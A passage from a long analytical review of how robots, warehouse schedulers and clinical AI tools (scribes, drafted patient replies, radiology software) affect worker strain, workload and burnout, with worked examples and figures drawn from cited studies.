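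Riders elsewhere will wait longer. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that the main provisions of a Czech bill should take effect in January 2027. France's labour minister had said that the country would miss the directive's deadline. Eurofound (2026) records that Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, and that the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, passed a resolution in September asking the government for one. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

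## Robots and schedulers that count human strain

Laws and inspections restrain an algorithm from outside, but engineers have also built a measure of strain into the algorithm itself, either as a penalty, R − λ · E, or as a limit, E ≤ c. Most of this work concerns collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. A smaller part covers schedulers that divide work among many people. Almost all the evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. It can show whether a strain term changes what the machine does, and sometimes whether muscles work less hard, but none of these studies followed workers long enough to count injuries.

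### Turning a posture into a number

A robot's software can get joint angles from cameras or body-worn sensors, as automatic posture scoring does. In the laboratory, cameras usually track markers on the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Three angles at the shoulder and one at the elbow are often enough to describe an arm's posture.

The software then converts the angles into a strain score. RULA and REBA are hard to use directly because their scores change in steps, and a planner typically improves a posture through small changes, keeping those that lower the score. In RULA, lowering an upper arm from 40 degrees to 25 leaves the score unchanged, so a planner that goes by the score won't favor the lower position. Roboticists therefore replace the steps with smooth curves or train a neural network to approximate the scores. These replacements keep the weaknesses of the originals, including that they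 respond little to the pace of work.

A fatigue score also accounts for time, rising while a muscle or joint is under load and falling while it rests. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that calculates wear from a person's RULA score and how long they hold the posture. When the wear passes a safe limit, the software gives tasks to the robot until the person has recovered. Other systems estimate fatigue from muscle activity, which electrodes on the skin can measure.

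### Planners that guide a person's arms

One use for a strain score is motion planning, which determines how the robot moves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat strain as a distance from an ideal posture:

E = √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + (2a₄)²)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the differences between the three shoulder angles and their ideal values, and a₄ is the corresponding difference for the elbow. An elbow angle 20 degrees from its ideal therefore counts as much as a shoulder angle 40 degrees from its ideal. The team adapted RULA to find the ideal posture and based the joint weights on REBA.

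The planner searches for a posture with a low E that still puts the hand where the task needs it and keeps every joint within its natural range. The robot moves the workpiece so that the person's arm follows, pushing like a soft spring so that the person can resist. In a simulation with a simplified two-joint arm, planning a route took a few thousandths of a second, compared with about 15 seconds or more for an older method, so the robot can plan while the person is working.

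A second planner, in Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization*, is for carrying large objects. It minimises

α · s² + β · m² + γ · (sum of squared changes in joint angles)

where s is a smoothed REBA score for whichever arm is in the worse posture, and m measures how far each arm's ability to push against the load is from a reference value. The last term discourages the robot from moving people far from the grip they chose. Because the hands stay in place on the object, the planner also has to keep the distance between the wrists nearly constant.

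| Test | People | Comparison | Posture score | Muscle activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drilling, distance planner | 3 (27 trials) | a planner that ignores posture | 3.1%, 7.3% and 10.3% lower | lower in most muscles |
| Carrying, distance planner | 2 | a planner that ignores posture | 0.7% to 5.6% lower, depending on the arm | lower in most muscles |
| Carrying, worse-arm planner | 3 (30 trials) | the person's own starting grip | no average reported | on average 17%, 37% and 39% lower |

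The fall in muscle activity is better evidence than the fall in the score, because a planner that optimises a score should be able to lower it, whereas neither planner had muscle activity in its objective.

The drilling result may understate how much such a robot could help. Both planners started and finished each movement at the same points, so the improvement came entirely from a better route. Choosing a better place to drill could help more, because a person spends longer drilling than moving into position. In the carrying test with the same planner, the smallest improvement, from 2.89 to 2.87, was well within the normal variation of the measurements.

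The large reductions in the last row depend on how badly people held the object to begin with. One participant started with one hand on the top left corner and the other on the bottom right. In one of the trials shown, the participant who gained least had put both hands under the box. Warehouse workers with good lifting habits might gain less than the averages suggest. The objects weighed only 3 to 4.5 kg. The model also assumed that the trunk and legs stayed still, so it can't show whether the lower back benefited.

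Neither paper reports cycle times or how much effort the work seemed to take. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that factories could use the distance planner "without compromising throughput or safety". That may be true, but a robot that takes a longer route to protect someone's shoulder could slow the job down, and their published results don't rule this out.

### Dividing three tasks between a person and a robot

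Strain scores can also guide task allocation, the choice of who does what. The result depends on how much weight strain is given. In an invented example, three tasks have strain scores of 2, 4 and 7 for a person. Each takes the person 10 seconds and the robot 20, and the two work in parallel.

| Tasks the robot does | Time to finish all three | Person's strain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30 s | 13 |
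| strain 2 | 20 s | 11 |
| strain 4 | 20 s | 9 |
| strain 7 | 20 s | 6 |
| strain 4 and 7 | 40 s | 2 |
| all three | 60 s | 0 |

A scheduler that minimises time alone gives the robot one task, but it has no reason to prefer any of the three. The person's strain could be 6, 9 or 11, and the work takes 20 seconds regardless. Now let the scheduler minimise

time + w × strain

with w in seconds per point of strain. Any weight above zero, however small, makes it give the robot the hardest task. This nearly halves the person's strain compared with the worst of the three choices and costs no time at all.

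Reducing the person's strain further takes a lot of time. Giving the robot a second task adds 20 seconds and removes 4 points of strain, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 20 ÷ 4 = 5 seconds per point. Giving it the last task adds another 20 seconds and removes 2 points, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 10. With w that high, the person does nothing and the work takes three times as long as it needs to.

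Similarly, limiting strain to 8 points adds no time, while limiting it to 5 doubles the time. Operators should therefore check whether a different schedule would reduce strain without lowering throughput before they debate how much throughput to give up for safety.

### The same score at twice the pace

Suppose better tools halve all the times, so the person needs 5 seconds for a task and the robot needs 10. If the robot still does the hardest task, a cycle takes 10 seconds instead of 20, and the person's strain is still 6 per cycle. But there are six cycles a minute instead of three, so strain per minute doubles from 18 to 36. A scheduler that scores each cycle separately would not detect this increase.

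The penalty does respond a little, for an unrelated reason. Giving the robot a second task now adds only 10 seconds, so the scheduler would do it at any weight above 2.5. With w = 3, strain per minute would fall to 6, but with w = 2 the schedule would stay the same. Whether the person gets any protection from the higher pace therefore depends on the value w happened to be set to.

A limit per minute deals with pace directly. Suppose that the person can recover from 20 points of strain a minute. At 36 points a minute, 16 points of unrecovered strain build up every minute, or 960 in an hour. The scheduler can prevent this in several ways, assuming that each cycle has to finish before the next one starts:

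| Rule after the times are halved | Cycles per minute | Strain per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 6 | 36 |
| Pause for 8 seconds after every cycle | 3.3 | 20 |
| Always give the robot the two hardest tasks | 3 | 6 |
| Give the robot the two hardest tasks in 4 cycles out of 11, and only the hardest in the rest | 4.4 | 20 |

The last rule works because 7 fast cycles and 4 slow ones take 150 seconds and add 50 points of strain, or 20 a minute. Output is about a quarter lower than with no limit, but 4.4 cycles a minute is still 47% more than before the new tools arrived, and the person's strain has risen by only 2 points a minute. The scheduler keeps nearly half of the productivity gain when it varies who does the hard tasks, compared with about a ninth when it just makes everyone wait.

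Like the lifting index, a limit per minute can miss bursts of hard work if it averages over too long a period, such as a whole day. A fatigue score avoids this because it tracks how much strain the person hasn't yet recovered from.

### Spreading weight across pickers

With many workers, a scheduler can also choose which person does a hard task. *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking* (Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simulated grocery warehouse. Robots drive to the shelves and wait for a human picker to load the goods. Whenever a picker becomes free, the software chooses where to send them. Some products weigh about a kilogram, and others ten or fifteen times as much.

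The software tries to finish all the orders quickly and to minimise the standard deviation, across pickers, of the total weight each has lifted. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The simulation included varying walking speeds, robots getting in one another's way, and delays averaging a minute about once every 50 picks. The method produces a range of policies that give fairness different priority, so a manager can see how long the orders take at each degree of fairness.

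| Warehouse | Policy | Time to finish (s) | Spread in weight lifted (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, 10 pickers | company's existing rule | 10,087 | 442 |
| | speed only | 8,586 | 308 |
| | balanced | 9,164 | 66 |
| | very even | 12,431 | 43 |
| Large, 30 pickers | company's existing rule | 9,569 | 472 |
| | speed only | 6,540 | 228 |
| | mostly speed | 7,400 | 226 |
| | some balance | 8,116 | 139 |
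| | balanced | 8,296 | 76 |
| | very even | 15,474 | 65 |

In the small warehouse, the balanced policy is 6.7% slower than the one trained only for speed, but its spread is 78.6% smaller. That adds about 2.4 seconds for each kilogram of spread removed. Going from the balanced policy to the very even one adds about 142 seconds per kilogram, which few managers would want.

Fairness slows work more in the large warehouse, where the balanced policy is 27% slower than the fastest. It still beats the company's existing rule on both speed and fairness. Imperfect training may explain some of the slowdown. When Smit and colleagues moved the small warehouse's balanced policy to a medium-sized warehouse, it was only 1.8% slower than the speed-only policy trained there, with a spread of 69 kg instead of 302. It also did better than the balanced policies trained in the medium warehouse, so looking only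 at policies trained on site would have overestimated how much fairness slows work.

The human term is the standard deviation of the pickers' loads, so it measures how evenly the software shares out the weight, but not how much weight there is. It wouldn't change if every picker lifted an extra tonne. The total weight is the same under every policy because the pickers have to pick every item.

The average picker may even end up under more strain. In the large warehouse, the speed-only policy finishes the same work in 32% less time than the company's rule, so the average picker lifts 46% more weight per hour. With the balanced policy, the increase is 15%. The simulated pickers handle each item no faster, but they spend less time walking and waiting between lifts, and some of that time was rest. If the warehouse uses the time saved to let people go home earlier or take longer breaks, the policy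 is probably an improvement for nearly everyone, but if it fills the time with more orders, each picker lifts more over the shift.

Total weight is also a crude measure of exposure. It treats one 15 kg crate as equal to fifteen 1 kg boxes, although the crate is likely to do more damage, and it leaves out how far people reach or bend. But it would detect a scheduler that sends every heavy shelf to the same person, and it needs only data a warehouse already has. The industrial partner, the warehouse automation company Vanderlande, was implementing the method in 2024.

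### Queues at Amazon's staffed stations

Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, studied a related problem with several objectives in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*. They simulated emptying partly filled storage boxes, or totes, into one another to free up space. People can handle every item, but robots can handle only some. The software chooses which totes to send to which stations and tries to maximise the number emptied per hour.

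The software has to respect limits on the number of large totes on the floor, the ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled, the queues at robot stations, and the queues at stations staffed by people. If a policy breaks a limit during training, the weight on that constraint rises and the software trains again. If the policy stays within the limit, the weight falls. People still have to choose the limits, but they don't have to guess λ in advance.

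| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Room left under the limit for staffed stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints | 61.8 | −563 |
| All constraints | 20.5 | 83 |
| Random choices | 9.2 | −33 |

Output fell by two-thirds when the policy had to respect the limits. The staffed stations were only part of the reason, because the unconstrained policy also broke the rule on the ratio of totes. The constrained policy left room under all four limits, so a better policy might recover some of the lost output.

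The human term here counts only the totes waiting at a station and doesn't measure weight, posture, pace or fatigue. The paper's concern is capacity, because staffed stations take it away from other work. A shorter queue might make a job feel less pressured, but in a real building, managers could also shorten the queue by getting people to work faster, which would increase strain while improving the measure. Calling this limit a protection for workers would be a mistake, although the same method could enforce a limit on strain if someone supplied a strain score.

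### Schedulers that give people breaks

A few schedulers include fatigue or stress. Vermin, Abbink and Schulte (2023), in *Bi-Objective Job-Shop Scheduling Considering Human Fatigue in Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, included fatigue in a two-objective schedule for an online grocer. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe and Efficient Swarm-Human Collaboration*, accounted for fatigue when dividing deliveries between people and robots, and tested the method in a numerical simulation. Their model has a charging mode in which robots recharge and people go to a rest area. They argue that considering fatigue can raise productivity. That gives a company a reason to use the scheduler, but only as long as the productivity gained from rest makes up for the working time lost.

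*Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking* is the closest match to the picking station. It covers warehouses where robots bring the shelves to people. The robots' reward includes human stress and recovery, based on sensor data, as well as the usual performance measures. The robots assign short breaks as well as orders. The approach cut the time people spent under stress by up to 50% compared with the other policies tested, and kept efficiency comparable.

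This is encouraging because a throughput objective tends to remove breaks. But "up to" means that 50% was the best case, and stress is different from wear on a tendon. A calm, practised picker could show little stress all day and still develop a sore wrist, so a scheduler like this one would need a second score for strain on the hands and back.

### Better scores without less strain

The smoothed REBA score in the worse-arm planner still has a step that an optimiser could exploit. Li and colleagues wanted to remove REBA's steps, but their published formula jumps where the upper arm passes 45 degrees. Lowering the arm from 46 degrees to 44 cuts that joint's score from 2.02 to 1.10, while lowering it from 44 to 42 cuts it by only another 0.05. A planner using this formula would gain a lot by bringing the arm just below 45 degrees and little by lowering it further. The step may be a misprint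 and is easy to fix, but nobody would notice it from the score alone.

Strain can also move from one part of the body to another. In one test, two people carried a wooden screen. The improved posture reduced average muscle activity by 48%, but activity in the left triceps more than doubled, from 0.084 to 0.181, making it the hardest-working of the eight muscles measured. That was still below the right biceps' earlier level of 0.285, so the change is probably a good trade for one short carry. Someone who repeated the movement all day could tire the triceps instead of the biceps.

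This shift showed up in measurements of muscle activity, which neither planner optimises. Electrodes on the arms can't detect a load that has moved to the back, so workers' own reports of discomfort would still be useful. A designer can also look for loopholes before deployment by running the optimiser to find the lowest possible score and having an ergonomist review the result. If the ergonomist wouldn't want to work that way for an hour, the score needs changing.

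### Averages that hide one overloaded person

A small standard deviation doesn't guarantee that nobody has an excessive load. With ten pickers and a standard deviation of 66 kg, one person could lift almost 200 kg more than the average if the other nine all lifted slightly less than average. With 30 pickers and a standard deviation of 76 kg, one person could lift about 400 kg more. The standard deviation could be the same in a group where everyone differs a little from the average, so we can't tell the two cases apart from that figure alone.

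Scoring a schedule by the strain on the worst-off person solves this, much as the carrying planner scores the worse arm. But if the scheduler counts only the maximum, and three pickers have strain of 10, 2 and 2, it could raise the other two to 10 without any penalty. Adding a small weight on total strain prevents that. A limit for each person is simpler, and it also protects people when the whole warehouse is busy and everyone's load rises.

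Averages over time create the same problem. In the tote study, the training method guarantees the limits only for a mixture of policies, so one policy could overload the staffed stations as long as another left them nearly idle. Sengupta and colleagues recognise this and propose counting only violations, so that spare room under a limit can't cancel them out. They also found individual policies that met all the constraints. But each constraint still applies to a total over ten simulated days. That works for managing storage space but not fatigue, because a quiet Thursday could offset an overloaded Monday.

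### Relief that costs attention or choice

A robot that puts someone's arm in a better position also takes some control away from them. In one of the distance planner's tests, the person's hand was fixed to the robot's and followed its movements. Following a machine may take attention, which neither planner's tests measured. People may also object to a schedule that protects their backs but tells them what to do every ten seconds.

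Merlo and colleagues tested how much choice matters. Fourteen people each worked with a robot arm to assemble two pictures from 14 flat puzzle pieces. Each person did this under two conditions, in random order. In one, they picked any available piece and told the robot their preferences in ordinary speech, and the robot worked around them. In the other, the software assigned every piece to either the person or the robot.

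When participants had free choice, they reported significantly less frustration on the NASA-TLX. The other scales didn't differ significantly, although mental demand was slightly higher. Participants also finished sooner and spent less time waiting. Only one person preferred being told what to do, because they trusted the robot to optimise the work.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of choice. In the version with assigned pieces, the robot also set the pace, and working at an imposed pace can cause stress by itself. The puzzle pieces put no real load on the body, so the results can't show whether people would choose well between heavy and light tasks. Someone in a hurry might, for example, take a heavy box because it's nearest.

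Still, a system can give people a choice of tasks and keep their strain low. In the three-task example, the robot could start with the strain-7 task and leave the person to do the other two in either order. The work takes 20 seconds and the person's strain is 6, the same as in the best schedule that assigns every task. The software in this experiment could work like that with a small change. It gives each task a rating, and the robot takes the available task with the lowest one. Lowering the ratings of high-strain tasks would send the robot to them first, without giving the person any orders. Merlo and colleagues note that their framework could include ergonomic scores, but they didn't use any.

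### The monitoring that a strain score needs

A system that limits each person's strain has to collect information about that person. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, review robots that use muscle activity, heart signals, sweating, brain activity and eye movements to infer what people intend and how they are coping. They consider signals that people can't consciously control useful because they add to what someone says or does. Employees have reason to worry about such signals, because a worker who chooses not to tell a manager about a bad night or a sore shoulder can't control what an electrode picks up.

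The information could also be used against the people it is meant to protect. A record of who tires first, kept so that a scheduler can give those workers lighter work, would also help a manager decide whose contract not to renew. Workers who suspect this might take off the sensors or hide their fatigue, which would make the score less accurate for those who need it most.

Many useful limits need much less data. A company could measure each task's strain once, with volunteers, and apply that score to anyone who does the task. Smit and colleagues' fairness term needs only the weight of each item and a record of who picked it. Neither method requires a camera on the worker, but both would miss differences in how people work and how quickly they recover.

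Where individual data would help, a device that the worker keeps could calculate fatigue and send the scheduler only a request for lighter work. These requests still reveal something about the worker, so the company would need a rule against using them in decisions about pay or dismissal. Asking people is another option, and it needs no sensors. Merlo and colleagues describe a system in which someone can say "I have a back pain", and a language model makes the scheduler less likely to give them tasks that strain the back. But if lighter work means fewer picks, and fewer picks can lead to a warning, many people won't report back pain, so the company has to lower a worker's target when it lightens their work.

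## AI documentation, message drafting and image reading in medicine

Hospitals have run the kind of controlled experiment that Amazon's economists wanted for warehouse work. They gave AI software to some clinicians and not to others, sometimes for months, and asked both groups to rate their workload and exhaustion on established scales. In several of these studies, clinicians with the software reported a lighter load.

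### Three kinds of software and the checking they add

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the visit note. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.3 hours spent on notes for every eight hours of patient care. The scribe removes most of the typing and the need to remember each visit until there is time to write it up, but the doctor has to check the draft for mistakes and omissions.

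Other software drafts replies to patients' messages, which more than doubled during the pandemic. The doctor no longer has to write each reply from scratch, but has to read and judge the draft as well as the patient's message before sending anything.

In radiology, software can mark suspicious spots on a scan or give the whole scan a risk score. Marks save some searching, but the radiologist has to decide whether each marked spot matters. A risk score can save much more work if the hospital uses it to decide how many people look at the scan.

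Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies and called the added work of checking AI output *verification burden*, a modern version of Bainbridge's argument about supervising machines. None of the studies measured this burden separately with a validated scale, so their workload scores show the workload reduction from AI only after checking has offset some of it.

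### Randomised trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival called Nabla, or work as usual. The table gives each product's effect compared with usual work, with 95% intervals.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
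| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to 5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to 0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to 0.01) |
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |

The task load scale is related to the NASA-TLX and has four questions, so a fall of 40 points equals about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The Mini-Z covers burnout, stress and the work environment. DAX saved no measurable time, yet task load fell at least as much for its users as for Nabla's, a benefit that a hospital looking only at time logs would have missed.

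Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the averages understate the effect of using one. If all of Nabla's time saving came from the 29.5% of visits where doctors used it, those notes took about 32% less time. But every doctor knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement in the survey scores could be enthusiasm for a new tool, or disappointment among those who didn't get it.

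A trial at the University of Wisconsin followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. Three groups received the AI scribe Abridge at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. According to Gong and colleagues' review, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62). *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and that the benefit didn't fade during the trial.

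Time spent in notes fell by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour day. After-hours work also seemed to fall, but the result depended on a few extreme values. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was 0.19 hours, with an interval from 0 to 0.38. Participants interviewed after the trial nevertheless described after-hours work as rare, but there were only ten of them, and they may have been the most enthusiastic users.

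Smaller and shorter studies found much larger effects. In a two-week crossover trial with 40 clinicians, the NASA-TLX total fell from 221 to 118. (The review reports a 60.7% reduction, but these totals give 47%.) In a simulation with eight psychiatrists, it fell from 461 to 25. The UCLA and Wisconsin results are a better guide to ordinary clinics.

Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that exhaustion fell by 0.35 points (interval 0.12 to 0.58). But their *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect at a new hospital would probably lie, runs from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. One of the three studies tested drafted replies rather than scribes. The review rates the evidence for lower workload as moderate and for lower burnout as low, partly because most users had volunteered.

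Before-and-after studies without a comparison group have produced conflicting results on burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change. Most doctors in that pilot believed they were saving hours of after-hours work each week, but according to software logs, the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. Doctors' estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for logs, although their ratings of effort may still be accurate.

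### Mistakes in the draft notes

Doctors in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted them more closely in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. During a two-month pilot at another Californian health system, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts.

| Error in the draft | Share of notes |
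| --- | --- |
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it. If 5.3% of drafts contain a dangerous mistake, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would have to catch about one every day.

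Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can see a false diagnosis in the note, but can notice a missing remark about weight loss only by remembering it or going back to the transcript, and the scribe was supposed to remove that effort of memory.

The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the drafts untouched. Of the rated drafts, 68% had no reported problems, so the light editing doesn't prove carelessness. But individual doctors changed anywhere from 2% to 69% of the words on average, a range that is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

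*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found that doctors accepted a larger share of the AI's text as they gained experience. In the notes they kept, they left 80 to 90% of the text unchanged. Aslim and colleagues interpret the increase as doctors learning to work with the tool, but it could also be complacency. A workload score can't distinguish the two, because a doctor who stops checking will also report less effort. A hospital that judges an AI scribe by such a score should therefore also have someone compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, so that it doesn't mistake less checking for a better tool.

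### Why drafted replies can take longer and feel easier

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* studied 122 doctors at the University of California, San Diego. With access to drafts, they spent more time reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies became longer. The doctors still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

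*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a five-week pilot study at Stanford, directly measured how burdened clinicians felt. It found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, but task load scores fell from 61.3 to 47.3, according to Gong and colleagues' review, and exhaustion also fell. The Stanford team suggests that editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply.

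If editing a draft is easier than writing an answer, logs could show doctors taking more time while workload scales show less effort, because logs record how long a task takes and workload scales record how hard it feels. For example, a doctor might read a message for one minute at an effort of 40 out of 100, then write an answer for two minutes at an effort of 70. Multiplying minutes by effort gives a total of 180. With a draft, reading might take 1.3 minutes at the same effort and editing two minutes at an effort of 45, for a total of 142. The task would then take 10% more time but about 21% less total effort.

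Low use also helps explain the missing time savings. At Stanford, doctors used only 20% of the drafts. If they read every draft before deciding whether to use it, they read five for each one they use. At six seconds per draft, each one used would have to save 30 seconds to make up for the reading time.

Neither explanation rules out the simpler possibility that people who try a promising new tool tend to rate their work more kindly for a few weeks, and the Stanford pilot had no control group. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports a similar pattern in the live pilots, with low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

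Feeling less burdened is a benefit, but it doesn't shorten the workday. If longer, warmer replies encourage patients to write back, clinicians could also receive more messages, and a five-week pilot is unlikely to detect that increase.

### Burnout among radiologists in China

The largest study suggesting the opposite is a survey. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) invited 7,520 radiologists from 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023, and 6,726 answered. They measured burnout with the 22-item Maslach Burnout Inventory questionnaire and counted people as burned out if they scored high for emotional exhaustion or for detachment from patients. The AI group was the 3,017 people who regularly or consistently used AI to read images.

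In the raw data, 42.9% of the AI group and 37.3% of the others had burnout. But AI users worked longer hours and read more images (a median of 131 a day against 100). Liu and colleagues weighted the answers so the two groups resembled each other in age, income, workload, job satisfaction and other characteristics. This narrowed the gap from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3 (40.9% against 38.6%). With further adjustment, the odds of burnout were 1.20 times as high in the AI group (interval 1.10 to 1.30).

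The odds ratio for burnout was higher among consistent users (1.39) than regular users (1.17). This could be because AI caused burnout, but also because exhausted radiologists turned to AI for help. Even after weighting, the AI group read slightly more images.

The adjustment could also hide part of the harm. If a hospital buys AI and then gives its radiologists more scans, the exhaustion from those scans is an effect of the purchase, but weighting the groups to have the same workload removes it. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.3 points, and the survey can't show which.

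AI use was much more strongly associated with burnout among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, a measure that covered their knowledge of it, confidence in it and willingness to use it. In this group, consistent users had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of non-users (interval 1.33 to 4.71), compared with 1.3 times among radiologists with high acceptance. The scribe trials relied heavily on volunteers, so they provide little evidence about people who are required to use such tools.

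Some image software adds work. Gong and colleagues review a German study of 91 prostate scans in which reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, while the NASA-TLX score didn't change significantly. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI shortened the reading of normal chest X-rays and lengthened the reading of abnormal ones, probably because radiologists can move on from a clean result but have to look more closely at anything the software marks.

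### Fewer mammograms to read, with a harder mix

In breast screening, AI can remove whole readings. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and most images show no sign of cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked findings for the radiologists.

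*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader and that reading workload fell by 44.3%. The reduction in Denmark's national programme was 33.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that MASAI detected more cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.0), so the savings didn't come from missing cancers.

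Only high-risk scans still get two readers, so the average reading becomes harder. The table shows the effect for 1,000 women, assuming that one scan in ten is high-risk and using invented reading times of three minutes for a high-risk scan and one minute for any other.

| Per 1,000 women | Two readers for every scan | AI decides who gets two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of lower-risk scans | 1,800 | 900 |
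| Readings of high-risk scans | 200 | 200 |
| All readings | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Share of readings that are high-risk | 10% | 18% |
| Total reading time | 2,400 min | 1,500 min |
| Average time per reading | 1.20 min | 1.36 min |

The number of readings falls by 45%, but the time falls by only 37.5%. This is still a large saving, but radiologists will have to work faster if nobody updates their hourly target. A target of 50 scans an hour allows 1.2 minutes for each, which was just enough before. With the new mix, reading 50 scans takes 14% more work, so the target would have to drop to 44 to keep the pace unchanged.

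A harder mix of scans isn't necessarily worse to work with, since a radiologist who sees more suspicious scans may find it easier to stay alert. But someone who reads a scan alone knows that no colleague will catch a miss, and a count of readings doesn't measure how that feels. Follow-up can also add work. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, from the trial's interim analysis. If that difference is real, clinics would have to examine two more women for every 1,000 screened.

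The screening results and the Chinese survey are therefore compatible, because AI can reduce the load when it removes a reading but may increase it when it adds marks to a scan the radiologist has to read anyway. The 44% figure comes from counting readings, so researchers would have to ask screening radiologists in a trial to find out whether they are less tired.

### Extra visits in the time that scribes save

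If an AI scribe saves a doctor 20 minutes a day, one more 20-minute appointment uses up that time. This kind of *rebound* would make the doctor's work faster-paced instead of easier. Three studies from 2026 looked for it by comparing doctors with and without scribes, before and after the first group started using them.

| Study | Doctors and other clinicians with scribes | Extra visits per week |
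| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 at five US academic centres | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |
| Holmgren and colleagues | adopters at one health system | 0.80 |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 at one hospital network | about 1.3 |

Rotenstein and colleagues found that note-writing fell by 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, while total time in the records system fell by 13.4. The 2.6-minute difference may have gone to other work in the system, such as reading old notes or answering messages. Time in the system outside working hours didn't change significantly. A doctor with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes in total, and an extra half of a 30-minute visit would use 15 of them. So there was some rebound, but most of the time saved didn't go to extra visits.

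The visits were "extra" only in comparison with non-adopters. Weekly visits per adopter fell from 28.2 to 26.8 during the study, but visits per non-adopter fell further. None of the five centres required doctors to book more patients in return for a scribe.

The second study is Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. According to UCSF, where the team works, doctors who adopted the scribes had a 2.8% rise in visits and billed for 1.81 more relative value units a week. These units are used to measure American doctors' output and often to set their pay.

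Aslim and colleagues studied a longer period, about a year, and found the largest effect. Doctors had five or six more visits a month, about three more complex visits, and roughly 20% more output in relative value units. The increase began within the first months and lasted. The size of the output gain is uncertain because the paper reports it as 21%, but 35 extra units on the paper's average of 226.8 is 15%.

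More visits can explain only some of those units. Even at 2.80 units each, the rate the paper quotes for a long, complex appointment, six extra visits would add fewer than 17. Much of the rest probably comes from higher billing per visit. Aslim and colleagues argue that fuller notes record care that doctors were already giving. If they're right, part of the 20% isn't extra work and shouldn't count as load transfer.

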